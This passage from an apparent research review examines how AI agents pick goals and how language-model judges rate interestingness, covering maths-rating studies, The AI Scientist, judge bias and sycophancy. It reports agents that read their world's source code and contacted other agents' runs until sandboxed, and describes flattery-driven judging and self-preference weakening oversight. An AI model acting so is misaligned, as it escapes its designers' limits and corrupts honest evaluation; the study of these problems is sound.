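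The agent often proposed the same task again because it hadn't recorded finishing it. When Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to save each task with its actions and outcome, the tasks became more diverse. A user could also steer it towards novelty, but the effect soon wore off because the agent didn't save the advice. These are informal observations of one small model, without counts or a comparison group. They suggest that some repetition comes from poor records, which a task archive can fix. An archive can't prevent all repetition, because GPT-5 repeated itself in the potion game despite having a complete record of its turns.

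The best evidence on the other side comes from Cloos and colleagues, who left agents on a simulated island. The thirteen Claude agents started from the same conditions but took up different activities and developed in different directions. Their start-up file encouraged curiosity, which might explain the variety, but the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities when they ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter prompt.

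The choice of model mattered more. Five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the same start-up file but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent much of their time resting or tidying their notes.

Even the Claude agents had help staying active. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so Cloos and colleagues cleared each agent's context every hour, leaving only its saved files, and reset the island to its original state. An automatic message also told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent would stay inventive for thirty hours without this help.

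An agent's own notes can also narrow its choice of goals. The agent that spent twenty-five sessions drawing figures had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and concluded that climbing was futile, although other agents routinely climbed by jumping. From then on, its notes included advice against spending time on a whole class of goals, and it rarely tested the belief, so the error went uncorrected. A goal filter that relies on a task archive has the same weakness if the archive wrongly lists a skill as impossible.

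The agents sometimes chose activities the researchers didn't want. In early runs, some agents read the source code of their world or came across other agents' runs and started interacting with them. A curious agent would find these things interesting, and nothing in the way the agents chose activities prevented them, so the researchers had to use a sandbox to isolate the agents from the rest of the computer.

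Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) discuss whether any of this counts as curiosity in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper with no experiment. They argue that today's agents explore by drawing varied outputs from a model that never changes. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions through experience, picks actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned. To be open-ended, it must also decide for itself what to investigate.

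They propose tests for most of these requirements. For example, a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task. The potion game comes close to this test. GPT-5 almost always brewed a known potion, which teaches the player nothing. But a known recipe also guarantees a full flask, so the two options weren't equally rewarding. Some of the island agents look more curious by this standard. One noticed that objects flew further when thrown during a jump, predicted that a throw made while falling would travel less far, tested this and wrote down the result.

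Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model can improve its predictions by reading new observations in its prompt, but they object that this alone doesn't make it act in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears with the prompt. Written notes partly answer the second objection. The paper also describes SENSEI, a system that learns to predict its environment and seeks out what it is uncertain about, as having a notion of interestingness that is "fixed before exploration begins". This point applies directly to goal filters. OMNI's notion of interestingness was also fixed when Zhang and colleagues tested it, because the model that judged the tasks learned nothing from how they turned out.

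## Human and model ratings of interesting mathematics

The potion game tested which goals models choose, not how well they judge what people find interesting. Mathematics allows a more direct test, because people and models can rate the same problems. It also clearly requires a way to filter out dull results, since a computer can derive true statements from a set of axioms indefinitely, and almost all of them will be uninteresting, like 28 + 13 = 41.

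### Rating the same problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level experience of mathematics through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers told people to take part only if they found maths problems interesting. Each participant rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Participants could interpret "interesting" however they wished.

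The full set contained 18 problems. Eight came from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of school contests, and the researchers wrote a variant of each. For example, one problem is to find the fewest two-digit numbers that add up to 2024, and its variant changes the total to 500. The other two were controls: a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?" The researchers excluded anyone who rated the addition problem above 90 for interest.

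The researchers gave twelve language models almost the same instructions as the human raters and collected 20 ratings of each problem from each model. They averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in the human averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, and Mistral's models did best. When the researchers repeatedly divided the people into two random halves and compared the halves' averages, R² was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average human rating about as well as another group of people did.

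This comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. An average over half of the raters is noisier than an average over all of them, so a perfect predictor could score well above 0.72. The paper also doesn't mention leaving out the controls. If they were included, a sum that nearly everyone finds dull would raise the score of any model that rated it as dull. With only 18 problems, one or two such controls can make a large difference.

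People and models differed more in how they related interest to difficulty. Within each person's ratings, the R² between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. For models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, it was about 0.9 or higher. Some of this gap may be noise, because each person rated each problem only once. But if a filter's interest ratings closely track difficulty, it will favour hard goals whether or not people find them interesting.

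### What an average leaves out

R² does not depend on the overall level of the ratings. If a model rated every problem exactly 30 points higher than people did, R² would be 1, but a filter that accepted every problem the model rated above 60 would let through problems that people had rated at 31.

Average ratings also don't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a class would rate a geometry puzzle 100 and the other half 0, while everyone would rate an algebra exercise 50. A filter that uses the average treats the two alike, but a teacher who wants each pupil to have at least one problem they love would pick the puzzle.

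Mishra and colleagues compared the full range of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into another. If four people rate a problem at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a model rates it at 50 four times, the averages match. But the ratings have to move by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points, so the distance is 20.

The distance between the ratings of two random halves of the people was 9.5. Eleven of the twelve models were between 15.6 and 21.9 from the human ratings, with GPT-5 and o3 among the furthest. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the closest at 12.4, but its distance rose to 19.0 when the researchers lowered the temperature, so much of the variety in its ratings probably came from random sampling.

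Combining models worked better. The pooled ratings of three Mistral models and o3 had a distance of 9.1, about the same as between two groups of people. The researchers found this pool by trying every combination of models, so the good match could have been luck, but the distance was still about 9.1 when they selected pools on some of the problems and tested them on the rest. An engineer who wants a realistic range of reactions could ask several models. This doesn't mean that each model represents a particular kind of person, and Mishra and colleagues did not test whether any model could predict an individual's ratings.

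The study also compared people's and models' reasons for finding a problem interesting. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians, 48 contestants rated the importance of eleven criteria, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result. For each criterion, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models used only one or two points on the scale, even over 50 attempts.

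Mishra and colleagues conclude that people and models generally differ on why problems are interesting, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The contestants rated how important each criterion was for a problem to be interesting "to you", while the models rated how important it "generally is". People with different tastes should disagree about the first question, but a model could reasonably give the same answer to the second every time.

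The contestants also rated actual problems, but most of these received only one or two ratings, too few to compare with a model's ratings. The reasons they chose most often for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

### Problems written by models

The judge in OMNI-EPIC assesses tasks that another model has written, so it matters whether agreement with people extends to model-written tasks. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems and removed 12 invalid ones, all written by Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants then rated 24 of the remaining problems without knowing that models had written them. Each model's problems received an average rating close to 60, with no significant difference between models.

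People found many of these problems interesting, but the models were poor at predicting which ones. The best model had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. Models that agreed with people about the contest problems did not agree with them more than other models did about the new ones.

One possible reason is that the new problems were unlike the contest problems. In a map of problems by similarity, human-written and model-written problems formed separate clusters. The second test was also small, with 15 raters per problem, and had no obviously dull sum to make the ranking easier. Still, the second test is closer to how goal filters work, and the agreement almost disappeared there.

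### What mathematicians single out

A survey records how people answer a researcher's question. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, instead used choices that mathematicians had already made in the course of their work. The main source was Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Gangloff took 237,115 of its theorems and treated three kinds of selection as signs of interest:

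- **Marked:** contributors named the theorem as a main result in the documentation of its file. This applied to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four lists, which include a well-known list of 100 theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named:** the theorem's description calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. This applied to 1,684 theorems.

The three groups hardly overlap, so they reflect different choices. Gangloff acknowledges that they are imperfect signs of interest. A theorem may be on a curriculum because it is easy to teach, and a famous author's theorem may attract more attention than an equally good one by someone else.

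Gangloff then tested how well different measures could pick out the selected theorems. A measure's score is the probability that it ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same branch of mathematics, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The judge was the language model Qwen2.5-32B. It received each theorem's statement without its name and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider the result, from 0 ("a routine technical lemma") to 9 ("a famous landmark theorem"). The simpler measures came from the text of the library. Gangloff also trained a statistical model to combine 15 of them, using only information available as soon as a theorem is proved.

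| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results behind the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use of the theorem in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| 15 simple measures combined | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| 15 simple measures and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

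The language model did better than any of the simple measures alone, without any training on these selections. The combined measures did slightly better than the model, but they were trained on the selections and used information from the proofs. Gangloff also showed the model the proofs for a subset of about 24,000 theorems. On this subset, the two methods performed about equally well on marked and named theorems, and the model did better on listed ones (0.820 against 0.775).

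Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that teachers cover and surveys present as landmarks. That knowledge is useful for predicting which theorems will be on a list of great ones, but it may be less useful to an agent exploring an area that has no canon yet.

A score of 0.759 means that, on average, about 24% of the unmarked theorems in a branch rank above a marked one. In a branch with 10,000 unmarked theorems, that would be about 2,400. Some of these may be interesting theorems that nobody marked, but because unmarked theorems vastly outnumber marked ones, a mathematician looking for main results would still have a lot to read.

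The judge also had difficulty distinguishing the mathematicians' version of a theorem from small variations of it. For 1,467 selected theorems, Gangloff had the same language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, and kept the ones that a prover confirmed. With trivial rewordings removed, the judge ranked the mathematicians' version first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. It scored each version separately, and Gangloff suggests comparing the versions directly instead.

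The results were worse for definitions. The judge scored 0.549 at identifying Mathlib's main definitions, while a combination of measures of later use scored 0.677. Gangloff attributes this to mathematicians valuing a theorem for what it contains but a definition for what it enables. Some of an agent's goals, such as making the wooden pickaxe in Crafter, are more like definitions in this respect.

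To test whether the judge did well on theorems because its training data had covered them, Gangloff had it pick out the results that authors stated in the introductions of research papers. The judge scored 0.702 on papers posted after the model's release and 0.674 on older ones, so it was not relying on memory of the papers.

### Interest as progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has long argued for defining interest by a formula. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that data is interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to describe it more briefly. Let D be all the data the observer has, M₁ the observer's model of it before learning something, and M₂ the model afterwards. If L stands for length in bits, the idea becomes

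interest = [L(M₁) + L(D given M₁)] − [L(M₂) + L(D given M₂)].

Each bracket adds the length of the model to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. If the model's length didn't count, an observer could copy all the data into the model and claim to have explained it.

Suppose a student adds up the odd numbers and writes down each total: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on for 100 totals. The last is 10,000, so storing each one takes 14 bits and the whole table takes 1,400. If a program that prints a stored table takes 20 bits, the full description takes 1,420. The student then notices that the totals are the square numbers. A program that prints the first 100 squares might take 80 bits and needs no table, so the interest of the discovery is 1,420 − 80 = 1,340 bits. (The lengths of the two programs are invented.)

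A mathematician who already knew the rule would start with the 80-bit program and make no progress. Someone given a table of 100 random numbers would make no progress either, because no rule would shorten it. The student's interest is also temporary. Schmidhuber's earlier *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes known beauty as boring and reserves "discovery" for an unusually large gain in compression.

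Compression progress, like learning progress, therefore gives little reward for static or for skills already mastered. It also has the same gap, because a learner could make as much progress on the dates of a neighbour's bin collections as on prime numbers.

Gangloff tested a related measure on Mathlib, which estimates how much a theorem shortens the library. If u proofs use the theorem, the saving is

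(u − 1) × length of the proof − length of the statement,

because without the theorem each of those proofs would have to include its proof in full. A theorem with a proof of 200 symbols and a statement of 20 saves 980 symbols if six proofs use it. This measure belongs to the group based on later use, which scored between 0.58 and 0.63 in the table and added nothing to the 15 simple measures. That is evidence against using this saving to predict what mathematicians select, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's idea, which concerns what a particular observer learns and not the length of a shared library.

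### Predicting progress in advance

An agent can measure compression progress only after doing the learning, which is too late for filtering goals. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interest as the progress an observer can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress helps to predict it.

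They also explain why they don't ask a language model which goals are interesting, as OMNI does. They accept that this works in practice, but a model trained on human text can at best predict what a person would want to learn next. An artificial agent learns differently and has different prior knowledge, so the same goal may teach it more or less than it would teach a person. Language models also have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn.

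Their proof concerns an observer who looks for shorter descriptions of some data by considering increasingly complex models. The length of the best description stays level for a while, then drops when the observer finds a pattern. Let m be the complexity, in bits, of the model that produced the last drop, and t the complexity the search has reached. The probability of any further drop is roughly

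2^−(t − m).

The formula gives a chance of one in eight when the search has gone three bits past the last drop, and about one in a thousand after ten bits. It omits a correction that depends on the length of the data and can be large, so these figures show only how quickly the chance falls.

The result also depends on where the data comes from. It holds if the data is typed at random or is the output of randomly typed programs. If slow programs are much less likely than fast ones, the theory predicts almost no further progress after any pause.

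In practice, an agent should return to whatever produced an insight most recently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that the size of the last drop hardly matters compared with how recent it was. They contrast this with methods based mainly on the size of recent progress, including the one by Kanitscheider and colleagues that OMNI adapted to calculate learning progress.

To check the theory, researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, from about 34 million programs in one to 2.3 billion in another. They recorded how much shorter the best description of each output became as they allowed more running time. As predicted, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less further improvement remained on average.

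These experiments matter because the proof measures time on a scale that grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. But short random programs are very different from mathematics, and even more different from housework. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that an experienced agent might recognise a promising problem from its content, and that in some fields a long history of discoveries may be a better guide than the most recent one.

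Mathematicians also don't lose interest in a problem just because progress has stopped. Gangloff notes that they value a solution more the longer the problem has been open, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. This is compatible with the proof, since a breakthrough can be both unlikely and valuable. But a filter based only on expected progress in compression might drop such problems.

### Whose interest a filter models

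In the odd-number example, the same fact is worth 1,340 bits to the student and nothing to the mathematician. Novices and experts should therefore often differ about what is interesting, so anyone building a filter to model "human interest" has to specify which humans. Neither study measured this difference directly. Mishra and colleagues point out that their participants included neither beginners nor expert mathematicians, and the two groups they recruited answered different questions about different problems.

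Gangloff's results suggest that one model of interest may account for much of what professionals find interesting. A single set of weights for the 15 measures kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for the three kinds of selection in Mathlib. It gave higher scores to theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, deep chains of earlier results and links to several branches of mathematics. Separate weights for each branch did not improve the predictions. Individual authors also had stable preferences, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared.

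The agreement was weaker in Metamath, another library of formal proofs. Weights from Mathlib still worked fairly well for theorems named after people, scoring 0.672. But Metamath's contributors also name elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and on these the same weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing. A name can be a convenient label as well as a sign of interest, so the weaker agreement may reflect different naming habits more than different tastes.

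All these selections come from people who write, teach or formalise mathematics. None come from schoolchildren, or from engineers who value a theorem for what it lets them calculate. Gangloff suggests starting with the shared weights and adjusting them to the selections of the person or community the agent works for.

A prompt can also specify the population. Gangloff asked about working mathematicians, but Mishra and colleagues did not mention any group in their prompt, so the models could give their own judgments. A researcher could easily tell a model that the raters are twelve-year-olds and compare its answers with the ratings of real twelve-year-olds.

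Even if a model predicted people's ratings accurately, the designer of a maths tutor would have to decide whether to use the pupils' ratings or their teacher's. Pupils may rate a problem as dull because they don't yet know enough to see why it is interesting, and a tutor that follows their ratings might never show it to them.

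## The AI Scientist: bias and sycophancy when a model rates research ideas

The AI Scientist is a system of language models that carries out machine-learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed it with university researchers, including Jeff Clune, who also worked on OMNI and OMNI-EPIC. A research idea is a goal that takes hours of computing to pursue, so the system needs a way to screen out poor ones. In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the model that proposes an idea also rates how interesting it is.

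### Fifty ideas and three marks

The first version of The AI Scientist starts from a template, a small working program supplied by a person, such as one that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. It also receives one or two example ideas and generates fifty more. The prompt describes the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student" and includes the program, all the ideas so far and an instruction to propose the next one. The model justifies its idea and explains how it differs from the earlier ones. It then outlines an experiment and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

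The model then checks the literature by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds. It sees the top ten results for each query. It labels the idea novel if it has not found a paper that overlaps with it significantly, so a poor search can lead it to label an existing idea as novel.

Lu and colleagues ran the system on three topics with four models. The table combines the topics, and the last column shows the average score that the system's automated reviewer, built on GPT-4o, gave the finished papers.

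| Model | Ideas | Labelled novel | Experiments completed | Average paper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 2.2 |

The literature check removed 101 of the 616 ideas. Another 198, about twice as many, failed because the system couldn't get the experiments to work. The models' novelty rates are hard to compare because each model assessed its own ideas.

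The marks for interestingness don't seem to have filtered out any ideas. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent test of the first version, only the "novel" label affected what the system did next. The three marks, including the one for interestingness, had no apparent effect, though they could still influence later proposals if the model sees them among its earlier ideas.

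The marks were probably too generous as well. One idea, for a program that generates two-dimensional shapes by handling overall structure and fine detail separately, received 9 for interestingness and 8 on each of the other criteria. The automated reviewer later gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Lu and colleagues cite this idea as an example of over-estimation. However, a good idea can lead to a weak paper, and the reviewer gave this paper its top mark for originality.

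None of the three marks concerns harm. The reviewer's form has a field for ethical concerns, but the reviewer fills it in after the experiments have run. Checking this late is tolerable for small experiments with two-dimensional shapes, but Lu and colleagues warn that a similar system could create a dangerous virus before anyone intervened if it were told to find interesting biological materials and given access to a robotic laboratory.

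### An outside test

Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with GPT-4o on ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten. It labelled all twelve novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching, a standard technique for processing training data in small portions.

The two supplied ideas were more revealing because the researchers already knew that neither was new. One was e-fold cross-validation, a recently published way to reduce the computation needed to test a model. Semantic Scholar had papers using exactly that name, but the system neither recognised the idea as known nor cited them, even though its prompt told it to be "a harsh critic for novelty". In earlier trials, the system had sometimes labelled ideas as not novel, so it doesn't approve everything automatically.

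Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used only the first. Beel and colleagues tested only one topic with one small dataset, so the failure rate could be quite different for other topics or datasets.

### Letting people choose

The second version no longer needs a template. It starts from a broad topic and writes something like the abstract of a grant proposal (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). It can search the literature while developing an idea, instead of only checking afterwards. It then tries many versions of each experiment in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising ones to continue. The idea behind its best-known paper, as Yamada and colleagues print it, has a title, a hypothesis and a list of experiments, but no interestingness score.

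For that paper, people decided which ideas were interesting. The researchers wanted to submit to an ICLR workshop on negative results. The system generated about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to ask for practical applications. The researchers then picked three ideas for their fit with the theme and potential interest. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each.

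One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, and others, at greater cost. That is true, but the system would then have needed another way to find three good ideas among forty. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to see whether at least one paper could pass, not how often papers would.

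The paper was accepted despite a flaw in its experiment. It tested a method for helping a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that the method didn't help. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The two reviews they published don't mention the overlap.

### Do the models' scores agree with scientists'?

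Most of the evidence on the system's own judgments concerns finished papers. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer, by then built on OpenAI's o4-mini, with real decisions at ICLR. To reduce the chance that the model had already seen the outcomes, one test used papers from 2025, after its training data ended. The reviewer approved 83% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, was therefore about

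(0.83 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.66.

Two committees of human reviewers judging the same papers for another conference, NeurIPS, also reached 0.66, but their errors differed from the model's. One committee accepted only 17% of the papers the other had rejected, and it rejected about half of those the other had accepted.

This difference matters for a filter because most proposed goals are poor. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 ideas are good and that a judge makes errors at the same rates as the automated reviewer. It would approve 83 good ideas and 468 poor ones, so only 15% of the approved ideas would be good. A judge with the human error rates would approve 48 good ideas and 153 poor ones, raising that share to 24%. It would reject more of the good ideas, but far less time would go into bad experiments.

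Different models can make opposite errors. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 95% of the rejected papers when it made its own accept-or-reject decisions, so Lu and colleagues also tried accepting a paper only if Claude's score reached 8. GPT-4o-mini turned down 94% of the accepted papers. When Beel and colleagues gave the GPT-4o reviewer ten human papers, five accepted and five rejected, it approved only one of the rejected papers and none of the accepted ones.

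Research ideas are closer to goals than finished papers are. In *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation Using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write ideas for particular scientists, based on their publications. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these ideas from 1 to 5 for interest. A language model that had not been trained on the ratings could rank the ideas better than chance. Each idea was meant for one scientist, so the ratings measure personal interest more than general merit.

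Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers in language technology write one idea each. A group of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, rated these ideas and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The model's ideas scored higher for novelty, 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, when guessing would give 50%. The best model judge agreed with the raters 53% of the time, and the AI Scientist's reviewer only 43%. Because the raters agreed so little, no judge could have done very well on this test.

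*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would turn out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the model's earlier lead disappeared. Even a judge that perfectly predicted how experts rate proposals would therefore have favoured many ideas that later disappointed.

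### Preference for familiar text

The AI Scientist is a working but weak goal filter. Most of the bias experiments described below used other judging tasks, such as comparing summaries or chat answers, so we can only infer that their results apply to goal filters.

A language model can easily predict text it would have written itself. If a judge treats this familiarity as a sign of quality, it will favour its own work and anything similar. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 rated their own news summaries above others that people considered equally good. Training models to recognise their own summaries more reliably strengthened this preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models that made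 mistakes similar to their own.

The AI Scientist results show no obvious bias toward papers written by the reviewer's own model. GPT-4o was the reviewer in the 2024 experiments, but it scored Claude's papers higher than its own on all three topics, and Lu and colleagues also preferred Claude's papers. A smaller bias might still be present. The *Nature* paper reports that papers by newer models score steadily higher, and most of this is probably real improvement. But the judge and several of the writers were OpenAI models, so human scores for a sample of the papers would make the trend more convincing.

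Over many rounds, a judge's small preference could become a large one. Suppose a household robot's proposer starts by describing half its chores in a familiar way and half in an unfamiliar way, and the two groups are equally useful. The judge accepts 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. If each new round of proposals has the same mix as the chores accepted in the previous round, the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar descriptions grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and reaches about 6 to 1 after ten rounds. A check for duplicates would slow this down, but only for chores that are nearly identical.

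### Order and wording

A judge's answer can also depend on where a goal appears in the prompt. A language model's predictions depend on the position of each piece of text, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will treat two positions equally. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 15 models compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order. The effect of position varied between models and tasks, and it was strongest when the two answers were of similar quality. A goal filter often has to make such close comparisons. The nearest evidence from goal choice is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to pick the first potion on the list.

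Small changes to a prompt can also make a judge stricter. When Lu and colleagues added one example review to GPT-4o's instructions, the share of rejected papers that it approved fell from 11% to 4%, while the share of accepted papers that it turned down rose from 67% to 76%. The margins of error overlap only for the accepted papers, so the rise is less certain than the fall. A designer who adds an example just to show the judge the right format might therefore change how many goals it approves.

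The long-term effect depends on whether the order of the list stays the same. If the system shuffles the list each time, a chore rejected in one round has another chance in the next. The errors then act like noise, wasting some training without favouring any particular chore. If the order is fixed, the judge can reject the same chores in every round because of their place in the list, and the robot may never practise them. Storing the judge's answers and reusing them, as Zhang and colleagues did in OMNI, would make such an error permanent.

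### Different models with the same ideas

Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them further towards similar ideas of a good answer, so we should expect them to suggest many of the same things. Lu and colleagues report that the AI Scientist often produced very similar ideas in different runs and even with different models. For example, of the four papers they highlight on generating shapes, two split the work between two parts of a network. This is direct evidence because the AI Scientist sets its own goals, but Lu and colleagues don't measure how similar the ideas were.

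In one example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers were versions of two images, time as a river and time as a weaver. A single model repeats itself too. Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* also found little variety between runs of the same model, and raised the concern that models used in automated science could steer research away from what people want.

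Self-preference distorts which proposals a filter accepts, but when models converge on similar ideas, fewer kinds of proposal reach the filter at all. If every model suggests tidying, cooking and cleaning, the robot will never learn to help someone out of a chair, even if the judge assesses every proposal fairly. A task archive forces the proposer to avoid exact repeats, but it may respond with smaller and smaller variations. The problem is also hard to notice from inside the system, because five models that agree a list of goals covers everything important may all have the same gap.

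The effect is larger when many people use such systems. One laboratory that overlooks a line of research does little harm, because another will probably pursue it. If a thousand laboratories choose their projects with similar models, they may all overlook the same line of research.

### How training on approval leads to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to approve of whatever the person it is talking to seems to favour, regardless of merit. It can come from training on people's preferences, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. Suppose raters give honest criticism of a bad business plan an average of 6 out of 10, and warm encouragement 7. Training will then push the model towards encouragement, even if no rater wanted it to flatter people.

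In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, varying only what the user said about the text. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, so training models on user approval could make such answers more common.

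OpenAI saw this happen in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

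### How a judge could be flattered into accepting a goal

A judge that has learned to agree with its users may also agree with opinions in another model's text, so a goal filter could be biased this way even though it usually has no human user. Suppose the proposer for the household robot writes, "This exciting and highly original task will teach the robot to salute the kettle." The judge may accept this task more readily than if the proposer had written only "salute the kettle".

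The AI Scientist's prompt creates a similar situation within a single answer, because the model has to argue for its idea before marking it. This isn't strictly sycophancy, since the model has no one to agree with, but the argument could have the same effect. The finished papers also contain one-sided text, which could mislead a reviewer that relied on it. One paper describes a 3.3% worsening as a "3.3% improvement".

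The wording of a question can influence the judge's answer. "Confirm that this task is interesting" invites a yes, while "List reasons to reject this task" invites objections. A judge may also infer the designer's preference from context, for example if it is told that the system needs new tasks to continue. None of the studies of goal filters described so far measured how often this happens. A simple experiment would be to give the judge the same tasks with neutral, enthusiastic and critical descriptions and compare how many it accepts with each.

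A model that accepts most papers may have a low standard rather than be sycophantic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved almost every paper and GPT-4o-mini almost none, although both came from developers who train their chatbots on human preferences. The sign of sycophancy is a verdict that changes with the proposer's apparent opinion.

Over many rounds, flattery could spread even if nobody trains the proposer to flatter. Accepted tasks go into the archive, and the proposer is given some of them as examples. If the judge accepts enthusiastic descriptions more often, the examples become more enthusiastic, and the proposer copies their tone. Training the proposer on the judge's approval would speed this up considerably.

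### Making the judge harder to sway

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to hide the proposer's opinion from the judge. The designer can require a fixed format that gives only the task, the objects involved and the test for success, and can start the judge in a fresh conversation. In the AI Scientist, this would mean removing the argument and the three marks before using a separate call to the model to rate the idea. However, some arguments are useful. A judge may rate making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter as dull if it isn't told that the pickaxe leads to stone, iron and diamonds. The designer could let the proposer list later tasks that depend on this one, without letting it rate the task.

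Pairwise comparison helps when a judge gives everything high marks. If the judge has to choose between loading the dishwasher and saluting the kettle, it can't give both a 9. The system should run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and treat the result as a tie if the answer changes. But a comparison only ranks the two tasks, and both may be worthless, so the filter also needs a fixed reference, such as a chore that people have judged to be barely worth practising. Comparing every pair also takes many queries. For 100 tasks, it takes 4,950, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

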